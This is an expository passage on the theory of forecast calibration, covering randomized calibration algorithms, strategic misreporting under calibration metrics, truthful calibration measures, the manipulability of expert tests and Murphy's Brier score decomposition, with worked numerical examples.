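A forecaster can announce the base rate only if it knows it, and if the rate changes over the period, the stated probabilities will no longer match the observed frequencies. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster does not need to know the base rate to be calibrated. If it can choose its forecasts partly at random, it can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies for any sequence of outcomes, given enough events.

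The randomness is necessary. Suppose an opponent can work out each forecast in advance and makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is 50% or less. Each group in the table is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, so the ECE is at least 0.5. A forecaster that follows a fixed rule can't prevent this, because anyone who knows the rule and the past outcomes can calculate the next forecast. If the forecaster instead tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 60%, the opponent knows the odds but must settle the outcome before seeing how the coin lands.

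The short proof in Foster and Vohra's survey treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who sets the chance of each event. If the opponent had to announce each chance first, the forecaster could be well calibrated by rounding it to the nearest value on a grid. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's loss is the other's gain, then implies that some randomised strategy does equally well when the forecaster goes first. The proof shows that such a strategy exists but does not provide a practical one.

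Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a method simple enough to run by hand:

1. Choose a grid of allowed forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
2. For each value, keep a running error, which is the share of events given that value that happened, minus the value itself. Count the error of an unused value as zero.
3. If some value has an error of zero, forecast that value.
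4. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values where the lower one has a positive error (its events happened more often than forecast) and the upper one has a negative error.
5. Choose between these two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their errors.

The pair in step 4 always exists. The error at 0% can't be negative, because the observed frequency can't be below 0%, and likewise the error at 100% can't be positive. If none of the errors is zero, they must change from positive to negative somewhere in between.

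Suppose the forecaster has assigned 60% to 20 events and 13 of them (65%) happened, an error of +0.05. It has assigned 70% to 10 events and 6 of them (60%) happened, an error of −0.10. The error at 70% is twice as large, so the forecaster next chooses 60% with probability 2/3 and 70% with probability 1/3.

We can see the effect of this by multiplying the old error at the chosen value by the new event's error (the outcome minus the forecast). The new error adds to the old one if the product is positive and offsets it if the product is negative. A defensive forecaster keeps the same kind of product at or below zero.

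| | If it says 60% (chance 2/3) | If it says 70% (chance 1/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | +0.020 | −0.030 | +0.003 |
| It doesn't happen | −0.030 | +0.070 | +0.003 |

The average is the same in both rows, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. It is also close to zero, and a finer grid would bring it closer. Past errors therefore have almost no tendency to grow, and the running errors stabilize as events accumulate.

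Foster and Hart prove that in the long run the expected ECE is at most half a grid step, which is 0.05 for a grid of tenths and 0.005 for a grid of hundredths. No forecaster confined to the grid can guarantee a lower ECE. For example, if every event independently has a 5% chance, the closest forecasts on a grid of tenths are 0% and 10%, and both are off by five percentage points.

The forecaster never considers the event itself. Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting", because the forecaster works to correct its past record and makes no real prediction. They also think that because the method is easy, people should be less surprised by good calibration in practice. Of nearly 108,000 forecasts that the website FiveThirtyEight had placed at about 10%, 9% came true. Foster and Hart propose checking records like this for signs that new errors offset old ones, though they don't suggest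 that FiveThirtyEight's forecasters were deliberately balancing their errors. They also note that evaluators judge such forecasters by Brier scores as well.

### How quickly the error shrinks

With a fixed grid, an error of about half a grid step remains however many events there are. To bring the ECE down to zero, the forecaster must use a finer grid as events accumulate, but a finer grid puts fewer events on each value, so luck affects each group more. With m values and N events, rounding adds an error of about 1/(2m), and luck adds about 0.4 × √(m/N) if the events are close to coin flips. For 1,000 events and ten values, these are 0.05 and 0.04. To balance the two, m should grow in proportion to N^(1/3), and the ECE then shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3).

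This was the best known guarantee for more than two decades. Theorists usually state it as a total, N × ECE, which grows like N^(2/3). Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) were the first to lower the exponent, in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, but they did not say by how much. Their proof relied on the minimax theorem and so did not supply an efficient algorithm. Zhang (2026) found one in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*. Dai and Fishelson (2026) calculated the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.6629, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. Dagan and colleagues also show that even an opponent who ignores the forecasts can force the total to grow at least as fast as N^0.5439, so the true exponent lies between 0.5439 and about 0.6629.

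Other papers report much faster rates because they use easier criteria. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, fix a tolerance in advance, such as 0.05, and count only the ECE above it. The forecaster never has to refine its grid, and the excess shrinks like N^(−1/2), which they prove is the best possible rate. They also consider forecasters that announce a narrow range, such as 60% to 70%, and let the evaluator use whichever end is closer to the outcome. This improves the rate to 1/N and makes randomization unnecessary.

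*Smooth calibration error* relaxes the grouping instead. ECE puts forecasts of 69.9% and 70% in separate groups, and an opponent can exploit such jumps against a forecaster that follows a fixed rule. The smooth version gives each error a weight that can change only gradually with the forecast, and uses the weights that maximize the weighted total. Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting keeps this total below √(2N) without randomness. Randomly rounding the same forecasts to a grid then gives calibration in the ordinary sense.

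| What the rate measures | Average error after N events | Needs randomness? |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, best explicit guarantee | N^(−0.337) | Yes |
| ECE, limit that no forecaster can beat against every sequence | N^(−0.456) | – |
| ECE above a fixed tolerance | N^(−1/2) | Yes |
| Smooth calibration error | N^(−1/2) | No |
| ECE above a fixed tolerance, with narrow ranges as forecasts | N^(−1) | No |

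The table leaves out constant factors, but the guarantees for plain ECE are still clearly weak on the scale of a typical benchmark. For 500 events, N^(−0.337) is about 0.12. These guarantees cover the worst possible sequence of outcomes, and real outcomes are not usually adversarial. Where the base rate is steady, a forecaster that announces the frequency so far will soon be much better calibrated than the theorems guarantee.

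### Why an informed forecaster may misreport

A forecaster that knows the exact probability of every event can improve its ECE by reporting different probabilities. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from earlier work, which has three equal blocks of events. The forecaster knows in advance that the first block consists of fair coin flips, that no event in the second will happen, and that every event in the third will.

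Suppose that each block has 100 events and that the coin comes up heads 57 times. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout the first block, 0% throughout the second and 100% throughout the third. Its only calibration error is the seven extra heads, so its ECE is 7/300, or 0.023. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for all the coin flips, but then says the same for 14 of the events that it knows won't happen.

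| Forecast | Honest: events | Honest: happened | Strategic: events | Strategic: happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 57 | 114 | 57 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The strategic forecaster's 50% group now has exactly 57 successes in 114 events, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 114 × 0.25/300 = 0.095, worse than the honest forecaster's 100 × 0.25/300 = 0.083, because each false 50% adds 0.25 to the total squared error. The trick works however the coin lands. If there are too few heads, the forecaster says 50% for some events that are certain to happen, and each block is long enough to correct even 100 heads in a row.

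*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, by Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, interleaves the events so that a certain 0 and a certain 1 follow every coin flip. The forecaster can then correct the imbalance from each flip immediately. After a head, it forecasts 50% for the event that won't happen, and after a tail, for the one that will. Its calibration table is balanced after every group of three, but its Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167 because it forecasts 50% for one event in each group whose outcome it knows. Waiting until the end, as in the three-block version, raises the Brier score much less because most of the heads and tails have already cancelled out.

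Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that the problem extends beyond the unusually convenient events in these sequences to any set of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. For such events, an honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error grows at least in proportion to √N, while some other strategy's total grows no faster than a power of log N.

ECE can also penalise honesty when the forecaster sees no results until the end. In an example that Hartline and colleagues adapt, each event has its own probability, drawn at random between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster almost never repeats a number, so each event is a group of one and its observed share is 0% or 100%. Every group is therefore off by at least 1/3, and the honest forecaster's ECE is about 0.48. A forecaster who says 50% for 100 such events has an ECE of about 0.04. The honest forecaster has the better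 expected Brier score, 0.241 compared with 0.25. Sorting the forecasts into ranges would make the honest ECE far smaller, but merging them all into one group would give an ECE at least as low.

### Measures that remove the incentive

A calibration measure is *truthful* if a forecaster that knows the true probabilities gets the best expected score by reporting them. The Brier score is truthful, but it does not measure calibration. A calibration measure should approach zero for calibrated forecasts (completeness) and stay above zero for miscalibrated ones (soundness), but a perfectly calibrated forecaster of fair coins has a Brier score of 0.25 after any number of flips. A measure that gave every forecaster zero would also be truthful, but not sound.

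#### Hiding which events will count

Haghtalab and colleagues propose the *subsampled smooth calibration error*, which is calculated by selecting each event with a coin toss, computing the smooth calibration error of the selected events, and averaging the result over all possible samples. They prove that under this measure no strategy can beat honest forecasting by more than a constant factor.

The three-block example shows why this helps. The strategic forecaster balanced 57 heads in its 50% group with 57 events that didn't happen. A random half of the group might contain 31 of one and 26 of the other, which no longer balance. Both forecasters are always right about the events they call certain, so only the 50% group adds to the error. Averaged over the coin flips and the samples, the honest forecaster's error is about 2.8 events and the strategic forecaster's is about 2.1. The trick now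 removes about a quarter of the error instead of all of it.

Smooth measures have a drawback for people who act on forecasts. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 50% acts differently at 49% and 51%, but a smooth measure treats these forecasts as nearly the same. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao look for a measure that also limits how much such people can lose by taking forecasts at face value, compared with acting on the base rate. Their *step calibration error* adds up the errors of all forecasts at or below a threshold and reports the total for the worst threshold. They then apply the same random sampling.

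Any measure that protects every decision-maker and gives a small error to honest forecasts of fair coins will provably give an honest forecaster a much larger error than a strategic one on some sequence of events. This happens because a tiny change in a forecast at the threshold changes someone's decision. The problem largely disappears if a little random noise affects the true probabilities, so that they rarely sit exactly at the threshold. Under the subsampled step error, an honest forecaster's error is then within a modest factor of the lowest that any strategy can achieve, and this factor grows slowly as the noise gets smaller.

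#### Forecasts made all at once

If all the forecasts are in a sealed block, a measure can be exactly truthful. Hartline and colleagues construct one with only two groups:

1. Pick a boundary between 0 and 1 at random, and split the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each group, subtract the total of the outcomes from the total of the forecasts and square the result.
3. Add the two squares and divide by N².
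4. Average over all possible boundaries.

The proof relies on the variances of independent events adding up. In each group, the expected squared difference is the square of the forecaster's bias plus the variance of the outcomes. Every event belongs to exactly one group, so the variances add up to the same total however the forecaster groups the events. The forecaster can therefore lower the expected total only by reducing its bias, which is zero for honest forecasts. The proof fails for ordinary binned measures because they divide by the number of events in each group, which lets a forecaster reduce the contribution of the variance by moving events into bigger groups.

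This measure removes the incentive to misreport, but it is a poor test of whether a forecaster can tell one event from another. Over 100 of the earlier events, with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the honest forecaster's expected error is 0.00241, compared with 0.00250 for one who always says 50%. The difference is only 4%, and in a single test either forecaster's actual error can easily be twice the expected value by chance. A longer test does not help, because the random variation in the scores shrinks no faster than the difference between them. If the true probabilities in a set average exactly 50%, the two expected errors are equal.

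#### Forecasts made in sequence

Gokul and colleagues prove that no sequential measure can be truthful, complete and sound, even when the events are independent, because a forecaster that sees results as it goes has too many ways to repair its record. They introduce the proof with a simple case, assuming that the measure ignores the order of events. Suppose ten fair coin flips are followed by ten events that are certain to happen. All ten flips come up tails with probability 1 in 1,024. An honest forecaster then looks badly calibrated, because it gave heads a 50% chance ten times and heads never came up. If it also says 50% for the ten certain events, half of its twenty 50% forecasts come true and it looks perfectly calibrated. For long enough records, any measure that distinguishes good calibration from bad must give the second record the lower error. So a forecaster that is honest except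 in this one unlucky case does better on average than one that is always honest.

For measures that depend on the order, the proof changes a miscalibrated record, one event at a time, into a calibrated one. The two records have different scores, so at least one of the changes must improve the score, and the forecaster can gain by misreporting at that point.

The profit may be tiny, however, because the chance of such bad luck shrinks exponentially with the number of events. Gokul and colleagues show how to make a nearly truthful measure from an ordinary one:

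1. Subtract an allowance for sampling error, and count anything below the allowance as zero.
2. Add the Brier score, multiplied by a small weight.

The three-block example can be scored with an allowance of 0.05 and a weight of 0.1, applied here to ECE for simplicity, although the main result uses smooth calibration error. The honest forecaster's ECE of 0.023 falls within the allowance, so neither forecaster receives a calibration penalty. The Brier term then adds 0.0083 for the honest forecaster and 0.0095 for the strategic one. The strategic forecaster no longer gains by correcting chance miscalibration, and hiding what it knows worsens its score. Under the full construction, the honest forecaster's expected score exceeds the best achievable one by a proportion that shrinks almost exponentially as the number of events grows. However, the measure does not detect real miscalibration smaller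 than the allowance.

### When to report calibration, and with what

Calibration is worth reporting when people will act on the probabilities as stated. Foster and Hart give the example of a traveller who hears the forecast in an unfamiliar city. If the forecast is calibrated, the traveller can apply the same umbrella rule as at home, without learning what local forecasters mean by 70%. Calibration also lets one team in a company make forecasts and another make decisions. They describe a large online retailer whose purchasing team had learned to buy more than the old, badly calibrated forecasting model suggested. When the company installed a more accurate and well-calibrated model, it lost money until the purchasing team dropped the habit.

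A claim that the forecaster knows which events will happen needs different evidence. Consider a forecaster that gives each of ten probabilities, 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, to 20 events, and suppose that all of them are exactly right. A second forecaster says 50% for all 200 events. Their expected scores are:

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every probability | 0.07 | 0.17 |
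| Always says 50% | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The fully informed forecaster has an ECE three times as high, entirely because of luck in groups of 20. Publishing the ECE alone would make the less informed forecaster look better. Reporting the Brier score as well, with the score of a reference forecast on the same events, would correct that impression. A later section explains how to separate the parts of the Brier score that reflect calibration and resolution. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least calibration, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does.

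The calibration table should show the number of events in each group, and the evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the forecasts. Readers also need to know whether the forecaster could see interim results, because both the Foster and Hart method and the three-block trick require them.

To estimate how much error to expect from chance, the evaluator can also assume the stated probabilities are correct, simulate outcomes from them a few thousand times, and record the ECE each time. For the informed forecaster above, most results would lie between about 0.04 and 0.10. An actual ECE well above this range suggests that the probabilities are wrong. An ECE well below it, such as 0.01, should also be investigated if the forecaster saw earlier outcomes before making later forecasts, because even a forecaster that knew every true probability would rarely score that low.

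## What a pass or fail can prove

An evaluator who compares an ECE with the range that chance would produce is running a *test*, a rule that turns a record of forecasts and outcomes into a pass or a fail. A forecaster that knows nothing about the events can pass tests of its total and of its calibration. Economists have studied whether a more sophisticated test would detect this lack of knowledge, and have found that most tests an evaluator would want to use would not. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) calls this line of work "strategic hypothesis testing".

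A *true expert* is a forecaster that knows and reports the real probability of each event, given all the outcomes so far. An evaluator who doesn't know what process produces the outcomes will want an *expert-safe* test, one that a true expert passes with high probability, say 95%, whatever the process is. For example, a forecast of f implies an expected squared penalty of f(1 − f), so the evaluator can check that the actual Brier score is close to the average of these expected penalties. True experts will nearly always pass. So will a forecaster that says 50% every time, because its expected and actual Brier scores are both exactly 0.25 whatever happens.

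### Three versions of the theorem

Every expert-safe test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made has this weakness, though the ignorant forecaster usually has to randomise. Sandroni proved this in 2003 for tests that end on a fixed date. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the result to tests without a deadline, and *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended it to tests whose verdict depends on an infinite record. In each case, if true experts pass with probability 95%, an ignorant forecaster that knows the test can make its chance of passing as close to 95% as it likes, whatever the sequence of outcomes. The remaining risk comes from the forecaster's own random choices, not from the events.

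| Theorem | What the evaluator may look at | When a forecaster can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sandroni | Outcomes and the forecasts actually made | By a date fixed in advance |
| Olszewski and Sandroni | Outcomes so far and all forecasts up to that point, including those for situations that did not arise | At any time, but after finitely many events |
| Shmaya | Outcomes and the forecasts actually made | At any time, or only in the infinite long run |

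Shmaya's theorem requires the test to be a "Borel" function, but any rule an organiser is likely to write down meets this technical condition.

An evaluator therefore has to accept a tradeoff. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that a test everyone fails rejects ignorant forecasters, but it also rejects every expert.

### Why one random mixture is enough

*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example with two days of weather. The evaluator's benchmark forecast is 50% each day, so each of the four possible sequences has a probability of 1/4. A forecaster passes if it gave the sequence that occurred a probability higher than 1/4.

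An ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, rules it out, and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. It can do this with ordinary daily forecasts. To rule out two wet days, it forecasts a 33% chance of rain on the first day. On the second day, it forecasts 0% if the first was wet and 50% if it was dry.

| The forecaster rules out | Wet, wet | Wet, dry | Dry, wet | Dry, dry |
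|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, wet | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Wet, dry | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Dry, wet | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Dry, dry | pass | pass | pass | fail |

In every column of weather outcomes, the forecaster passes three times out of four. More data makes the test easier to pass. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences, and the forecaster fails one time in 1,024.

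The general proof uses the minimax argument that Foster and Vohra's survey applies to calibration, with nature as the opponent. If the forecaster in the table knew nature's odds in advance, it would rule out the least likely sequence, which has at most a 1/4 chance of occurring, and so pass at least three times out of four. By the minimax argument, some random mixture must do equally well without this information, and here that mixture gives each row an equal chance. Because an expert-safe test must pass every true expert, a forecaster that knew nature's odds could pass by reporting them. Some mixture must therefore pass almost as often without knowing the odds, whatever nature does.

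Here too, the argument doesn't show how to find the mixture, a limitation that *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) stresses. The calculation may be impractical for a complicated test, but the Foster and Hart method and defensive forecasting are workable methods for calibration and for lists of checks on averages.

### How much a pass is worth

All these theorems are about passing a threshold, and a forecaster can pass by a very small margin. In the ten-day version of Pomatto's example, the ignorant forecaster gives the actual sequence a probability of 1/1,023, and the benchmark gives it 1/1,024. A forecaster that correctly gives 70% to each of ten independent events will typically give the actual sequence more than twice the benchmark's probability. Both forecasters would usually pass, and their results would differ only in the size of the margin.

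The theorems also don't imply that an ignorant forecaster can match an informed one's average score on single events. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) note in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that strategic forecasts may stay far from the true probabilities and need only have the properties that the test checks. The theorems don't apply to a rule such as "the Brier score must be below 0.20", because a true expert on fair coins scores 0.25 and fails. An evaluator who uses this rule will fail some experts when the world is hard to predict, but no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing.

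To have a guaranteed chance of passing without skill, the forecaster must also know the test. Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 paper proves that no single mixture has a guaranteed chance of passing every test of the kind they study, even if true experts need to pass only half the time. A designer can therefore keep some checks secret until the forecasts are in, and deposit them with a third party beforehand so that entrants know the checks weren't chosen to produce a particular winner. Drawing the check at random from a published list with known odds doesn't help, because the theorem covers that case too.

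### Forecasts for histories that never happen

Some tests that are safe for experts do screen out ignorant forecasters, but they require the forecaster to state at the outset what it would say after every possible history of outcomes. For ten yes-or-no events, that means 1,023 forecasts, with one for the first event, two for the second, four for the third and so on. Thirty events would require about a billion.

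Dekel and Feinberg showed in 2006 that such a test exists, using an assumption about infinite sets (the continuum hypothesis) that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Under their test, nobody could determine whether a theory as simple as "always 50%" fails on a simple repeating pattern. Olszewski and Sandroni built an explicit test in 2009 without this assumption:

1. The evaluator fixes a list of outcome sequences, such as all those in which events eventually stop happening.
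2. Around each listed sequence, the evaluator marks out a neighbourhood, which contains every sequence with the same first t outcomes.
3. The evaluator uses the forecaster's own stated probabilities to make each t large enough that the neighbourhoods, leaving out the listed sequences themselves, have a tiny total probability.
4. The forecaster fails if the actual sequence is not on the list but falls in one of the neighbourhoods however tiny the evaluator makes that total.

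The evaluator can make a true expert's chance of failing as small as it likes, because it can make the total probability that small. A forecaster that picks its theory at random is certain to fail on some outcomes, because its possible theories all lead to neighbourhoods around the same listed sequences, and these neighbourhoods overlap so much. To carry out step 3, the evaluator needs forecasts for histories that haven't occurred.

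The guarantee has limits. The same paper notes that if only finitely many processes might produce the outcomes, an ignorant forecaster can still be nearly sure of passing, whichever one does. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) also shows that strategic forecasters can delay rejection beyond any date the evaluator names in advance, which is a serious drawback for a benchmark that has to publish results by a fixed date. The 2008 theorem still applies if the evaluator asks only for conditional forecasts a few steps ahead.

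Unlike a human expert, a frozen AI forecaster can be run on invented histories to see how its forecasts would change. A test designer can ask entrants to submit the whole system for this purpose, including any memory of past results it uses. The earlier forecaster that adds a tenth of its shortfall to 50%, for example, would raise its next forecast after an invented run of heads and lower it after a run of tails. Such a change may be honest learning if the events are related, so the invented results should concern subjects unrelated to the event being forecast. A large change then suggests steering.

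### Assuming something about the world

An evaluator can also stop requiring that the test pass experts whatever process generates the outcomes, and assume a limited class of processes instead. Suppose everyone knows the events are flips of one coin, whose chance of heads is 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Entrants must name that chance before the first of 1,000 flips, and they pass if the observed share of heads is within five percentage points of the number they named. An expert who knows the coin's chance passes more than 99% of the time, while an ignorant forecaster can guarantee itself only about a one-in-ten chance of passing.

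Now suppose the rules let entrants hedge by starting at 50% and moving towards the observed frequency. An honest forecaster who thought all ten coins equally likely would forecast this way. If the evaluator counts that view as possible expert knowledge, the test has to pass forecasts based on it, and the ignorant forecaster can make the same forecasts.

Sandroni and Shmaya study the class that contains all such hedges, the *exchangeable* processes, in which the order of the outcomes carries no information. With any finite number of events, an ignorant forecaster can pass every expert-safe test, even if the record is long enough to estimate the coin's chance of heads extremely accurately. An infinite record doesn't help if the outcomes may come from any process. If the process is exchangeable, however, an infinite record permits a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing,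 because the outcomes reveal the coin's exact chance of heads and the forecasts reveal exactly what the forecaster believed about it at the start.

Pomatto identifies which classes of processes allow a real test in finite time. The evaluator must be able to average members of the class into a process that is almost perfectly distinguishable from every one of them. The ten coins meet this condition only in part, which is why the ignorant forecaster still has a one-in-ten chance of passing. Processes in which the next outcome depends only on the current one meet it fully. The test then compares the entrant with an imaginary observer who starts with no preference among the members of the class and learns as outcomes arrive. For a given number of events and a given rate at which experts pass, some test of this type is at least as hard to manipulate as any other.

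For a benchmark, the imaginary observer can be a published program that learns base rates from past results. The organiser should also require a margin, such as making entrants give the actual outcomes at least 20 times the probability that the program gives them. If the program's probabilities are right, an ignorant forecaster then passes at most 5% of the time, however it randomises. A forecaster that correctly says 70% where the program says 50% needs about 36 events, on average, to reach that margin. The margin makes passing harder for entrants whose knowledge is real but adds little to the program's. The assumption that the program's probabilities are right may also be wrong, and Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) doubt that anyone can show that inflation or GDP belongs to one of the familiar classes.

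### Setting forecasters against each other

In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) extend the calibration table to several forecasters. Suppose A gives 70% to 100 events, of which 70 happen, and 30% to another 100, of which 30 happen, while B gives 50% to all 200. Each has a perfect calibration table. But if the evaluator groups events by both forecasts at once, B's forecast is 50% in both groups, while the observed share is 70% in one and 30% in the other, so B fails and A passes.

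A true expert passes this *cross-calibration* test whatever the other forecasters do. If a true expert is present, an ignorant forecaster fails for all but a small set of possible processes, though "small" is meant in a topological sense that doesn't translate into a probability. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) uses a simpler rule that picks the forecaster who gave the actual outcomes the higher probability. If one of two forecasters is a true expert, this rule identifies the expert within a fixed number of events, unless the other's forecasts are nearly always close to the truth.

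These methods are less useful if nobody is an expert. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version that two ignorant forecasters can rarely pass together, but it fails some true experts whose probabilities lie very close to the edge of a group. It also stops working if the forecasters coordinate their random choices. Sandroni and Olszewski later obtained a more general negative result in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (2009). According to Barreras and Riascos's *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2016), the result is that two ignorant forecasters can each pass a comparative test independently, even if the evaluator has unlimited data.

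A designer should therefore include at least one entrant with a known record, such as a panel of experienced human forecasters, and publish the joint table. The table requires many questions, because two forecasters with ten probability levels each produce 100 groups, and a round of 500 events leaves an average of only five per group. Two systems built on the same language model may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence for either.

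Entrants should answer at the same time. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers a decision-maker and an adviser when the evaluator sees only the result of the option actually taken. A suitable score can identify the better-informed of the two if they choose simultaneously, but in general no score can if one sees the other's choice first. Winning such a contest can also conflict with choosing well. With two options, no score that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions. This matters when ranking AI agents by the results of their actions.

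### Offering a contract

Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 paper shows that, for the tests its theorem covers, a contract that pays a fee in advance and imposes a penalty for failing can't deter ignorant forecasters while still attracting experts. If the penalty is $1,000 and true experts fail 5% of the time, an expert will sign for a fee of $50. An ignorant forecaster that randomises also fails about 5% of the time, so it will sign for barely more. Raising the penalty raises the minimum fee for both.

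*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) proves that no contract can separate experts from non-experts if expertise is only what someone already knows. This changes if experts can learn more. Suppose an event has either a 25% or a 75% chance, and a $5 pilot study points to the right figure three times out of four. Whoever signs the contract receives $45, names the less likely outcome, and pays $100 if it occurs. A non-expert who thinks the two figures equally likely expects to pay $50 and declines. An expert with the same beliefs can run the study first, which cuts the chance of paying to 3/8. The expert's expected cost, including the study, is then $42.50, which is less than $45, so the expert signs.

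Barreras and Riascos instead give each forecaster a small bonus, plus the amount by which its Brier score beats a rival's or minus the amount by which it falls short. Suppose an ignorant forecaster thinks the true chance may be 20% or 80%. If it says 50% and the rival knows the true chance, it loses 0.09 on average, and randomising its forecast can't reduce this worst-case loss. A bonus of 0.05 is therefore too small to attract a cautious ignorant forecaster, but a true expert always expects to gain. The contract works even for a single event. It fails if two ignorant forecasters agree to submit the same number, since both then collect the bonus.

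An AI system has no money to lose, so a benchmark would have to make the team that enters it risk money instead. The team could, for instance, put down a deposit and forfeit it if its system does worse than a rival by more than a set amount. Entrants should also be free to do research before they answer, since Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract depends on their being able to. A deposit won't deter a team that sincerely overrates its system. In the pilot-study example, someone who is certain, without evidence, that the chance is 75% expects to pay only $25 and signs the contract at once. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can keep out all such people.

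## Scoring single events against a reference

A forecaster that adjusts its later forecasts as results arrive can match a total, balance a calibration table and pass a test it knows in advance. It can't lower its expected Brier score in the same way, because that score adds a separate penalty for each event and later forecasts can't cancel earlier penalties. But a low Brier score may come from knowledge that everyone had, so its value as evidence of skill depends on the reference forecast it is compared with.

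### Why steering doesn't pay

Suppose the number of events so far exceeds the sum of the forecasts by a shortfall S. The next event has probability q given everything the forecaster knows, and the forecaster announces f.

| What the evaluator measures | Expected value after the next event | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gap between the totals | q(1 − q) + (q + S − f)² | q + S |
| Squared penalty on this event | q(1 − q) + (q − f)² | q |

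The two formulas differ only in S. If q is 50% and S is 0.2, a forecaster trying to match the total should say 70%. Under the Brier score, saying 70% instead of 50% adds 0.04 to the expected penalty on this event, and later forecasts can't offset it.

Earlier outcomes affect the best Brier forecast only through q, so the score still rewards honest learning from results. Foster and Hart (2022) state more generally in *Calibeating* that, if a random process generates the outcomes, a forecaster minimises the expected Brier score only by announcing each event's true probability given the outcomes so far.

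The score removes the reward for steering, but steering is hard to detect from it because a small correction like the one in the earlier coin example barely changes the score.

### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose that 8 of 20 events happen. One forecaster says 40% for all 20. Another says 70% for eight events, of which six happen, and 20% for the other twelve, of which two happen.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Events | Happened | Share that happened | Sum of squared errors |
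|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 4.80 |
| Sorting | 70% | 8 | 6 | 75% | 1.52 |
| Sorting | 20% | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 1.68 |

Both forecasters predict a total of exactly 8. The constant forecaster's Brier score is 4.80/20 = 0.24 and the sorting forecaster's is 3.20/20 = 0.16.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split such a score into three parts. The evaluator groups events by forecast and calculates:

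- Reliability = Σ (events in group ÷ N) × (share that happened − forecast)²
- Resolution = Σ (events in group ÷ N) × (share that happened − overall share)²
- Uncertainty = overall share × (1 − overall share)

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Higher resolution is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is the same for every forecaster. For the sorting forecaster, the parts are:

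- Reliability = 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.70)² + 0.6 × (0.167 − 0.20)² = 0.0017
- Resolution = 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.40)² + 0.6 × (0.167 − 0.40)² = 0.0817
- Uncertainty = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

One forecaster's score is its reliability error minus its resolution plus the uncertainty, which is 0.0017 − 0.0817 + 0.24 = 0.16. The constant forecaster has zero reliability error, zero resolution and the same uncertainty, so it scores 0.24. The difference comes almost entirely from resolution.

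Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the same parts come from comparing three Brier scores. The sorting forecaster's forecasts score 0.16. Replacing its 70% and 20% with the observed shares, 75% and 16.7%, lowers the score to 0.1583. A constant forecast of the overall share scores 0.24. Reliability is the first score minus the second, and resolution is the third minus the second. Siegert points out that an evaluator can therefore choose a different reference for the third score.

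Resolution measures how well a forecaster sorts events into groups, regardless of the probability it assigns to each group. If the sorting forecaster had said 20% for the first eight events and 70% for the other twelve, its resolution would still be 0.0817. But its reliability error would rise to 0.2917 and its Brier score to 0.45, which is much worse than the constant forecaster's.

Chance also produces resolution. If a forecaster assigned the same two forecasts to the 20 events at random, in groups of eight and twelve, its resolution would average about 0.013. If it spread the events at random over ten different forecasts, two events to each, its resolution would average 0.114, which is higher than the sorting forecaster's resolution. With 20 different forecasts, every group contains one event and the resolution is 0.24, the highest possible. The Brier score doesn't improve, because the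 reliability error rises too. An evaluator should therefore use few groups and report the parts together with the score. A later section describes a shuffle test that estimates how much resolution to expect from chance.

### Expertise and calibeating

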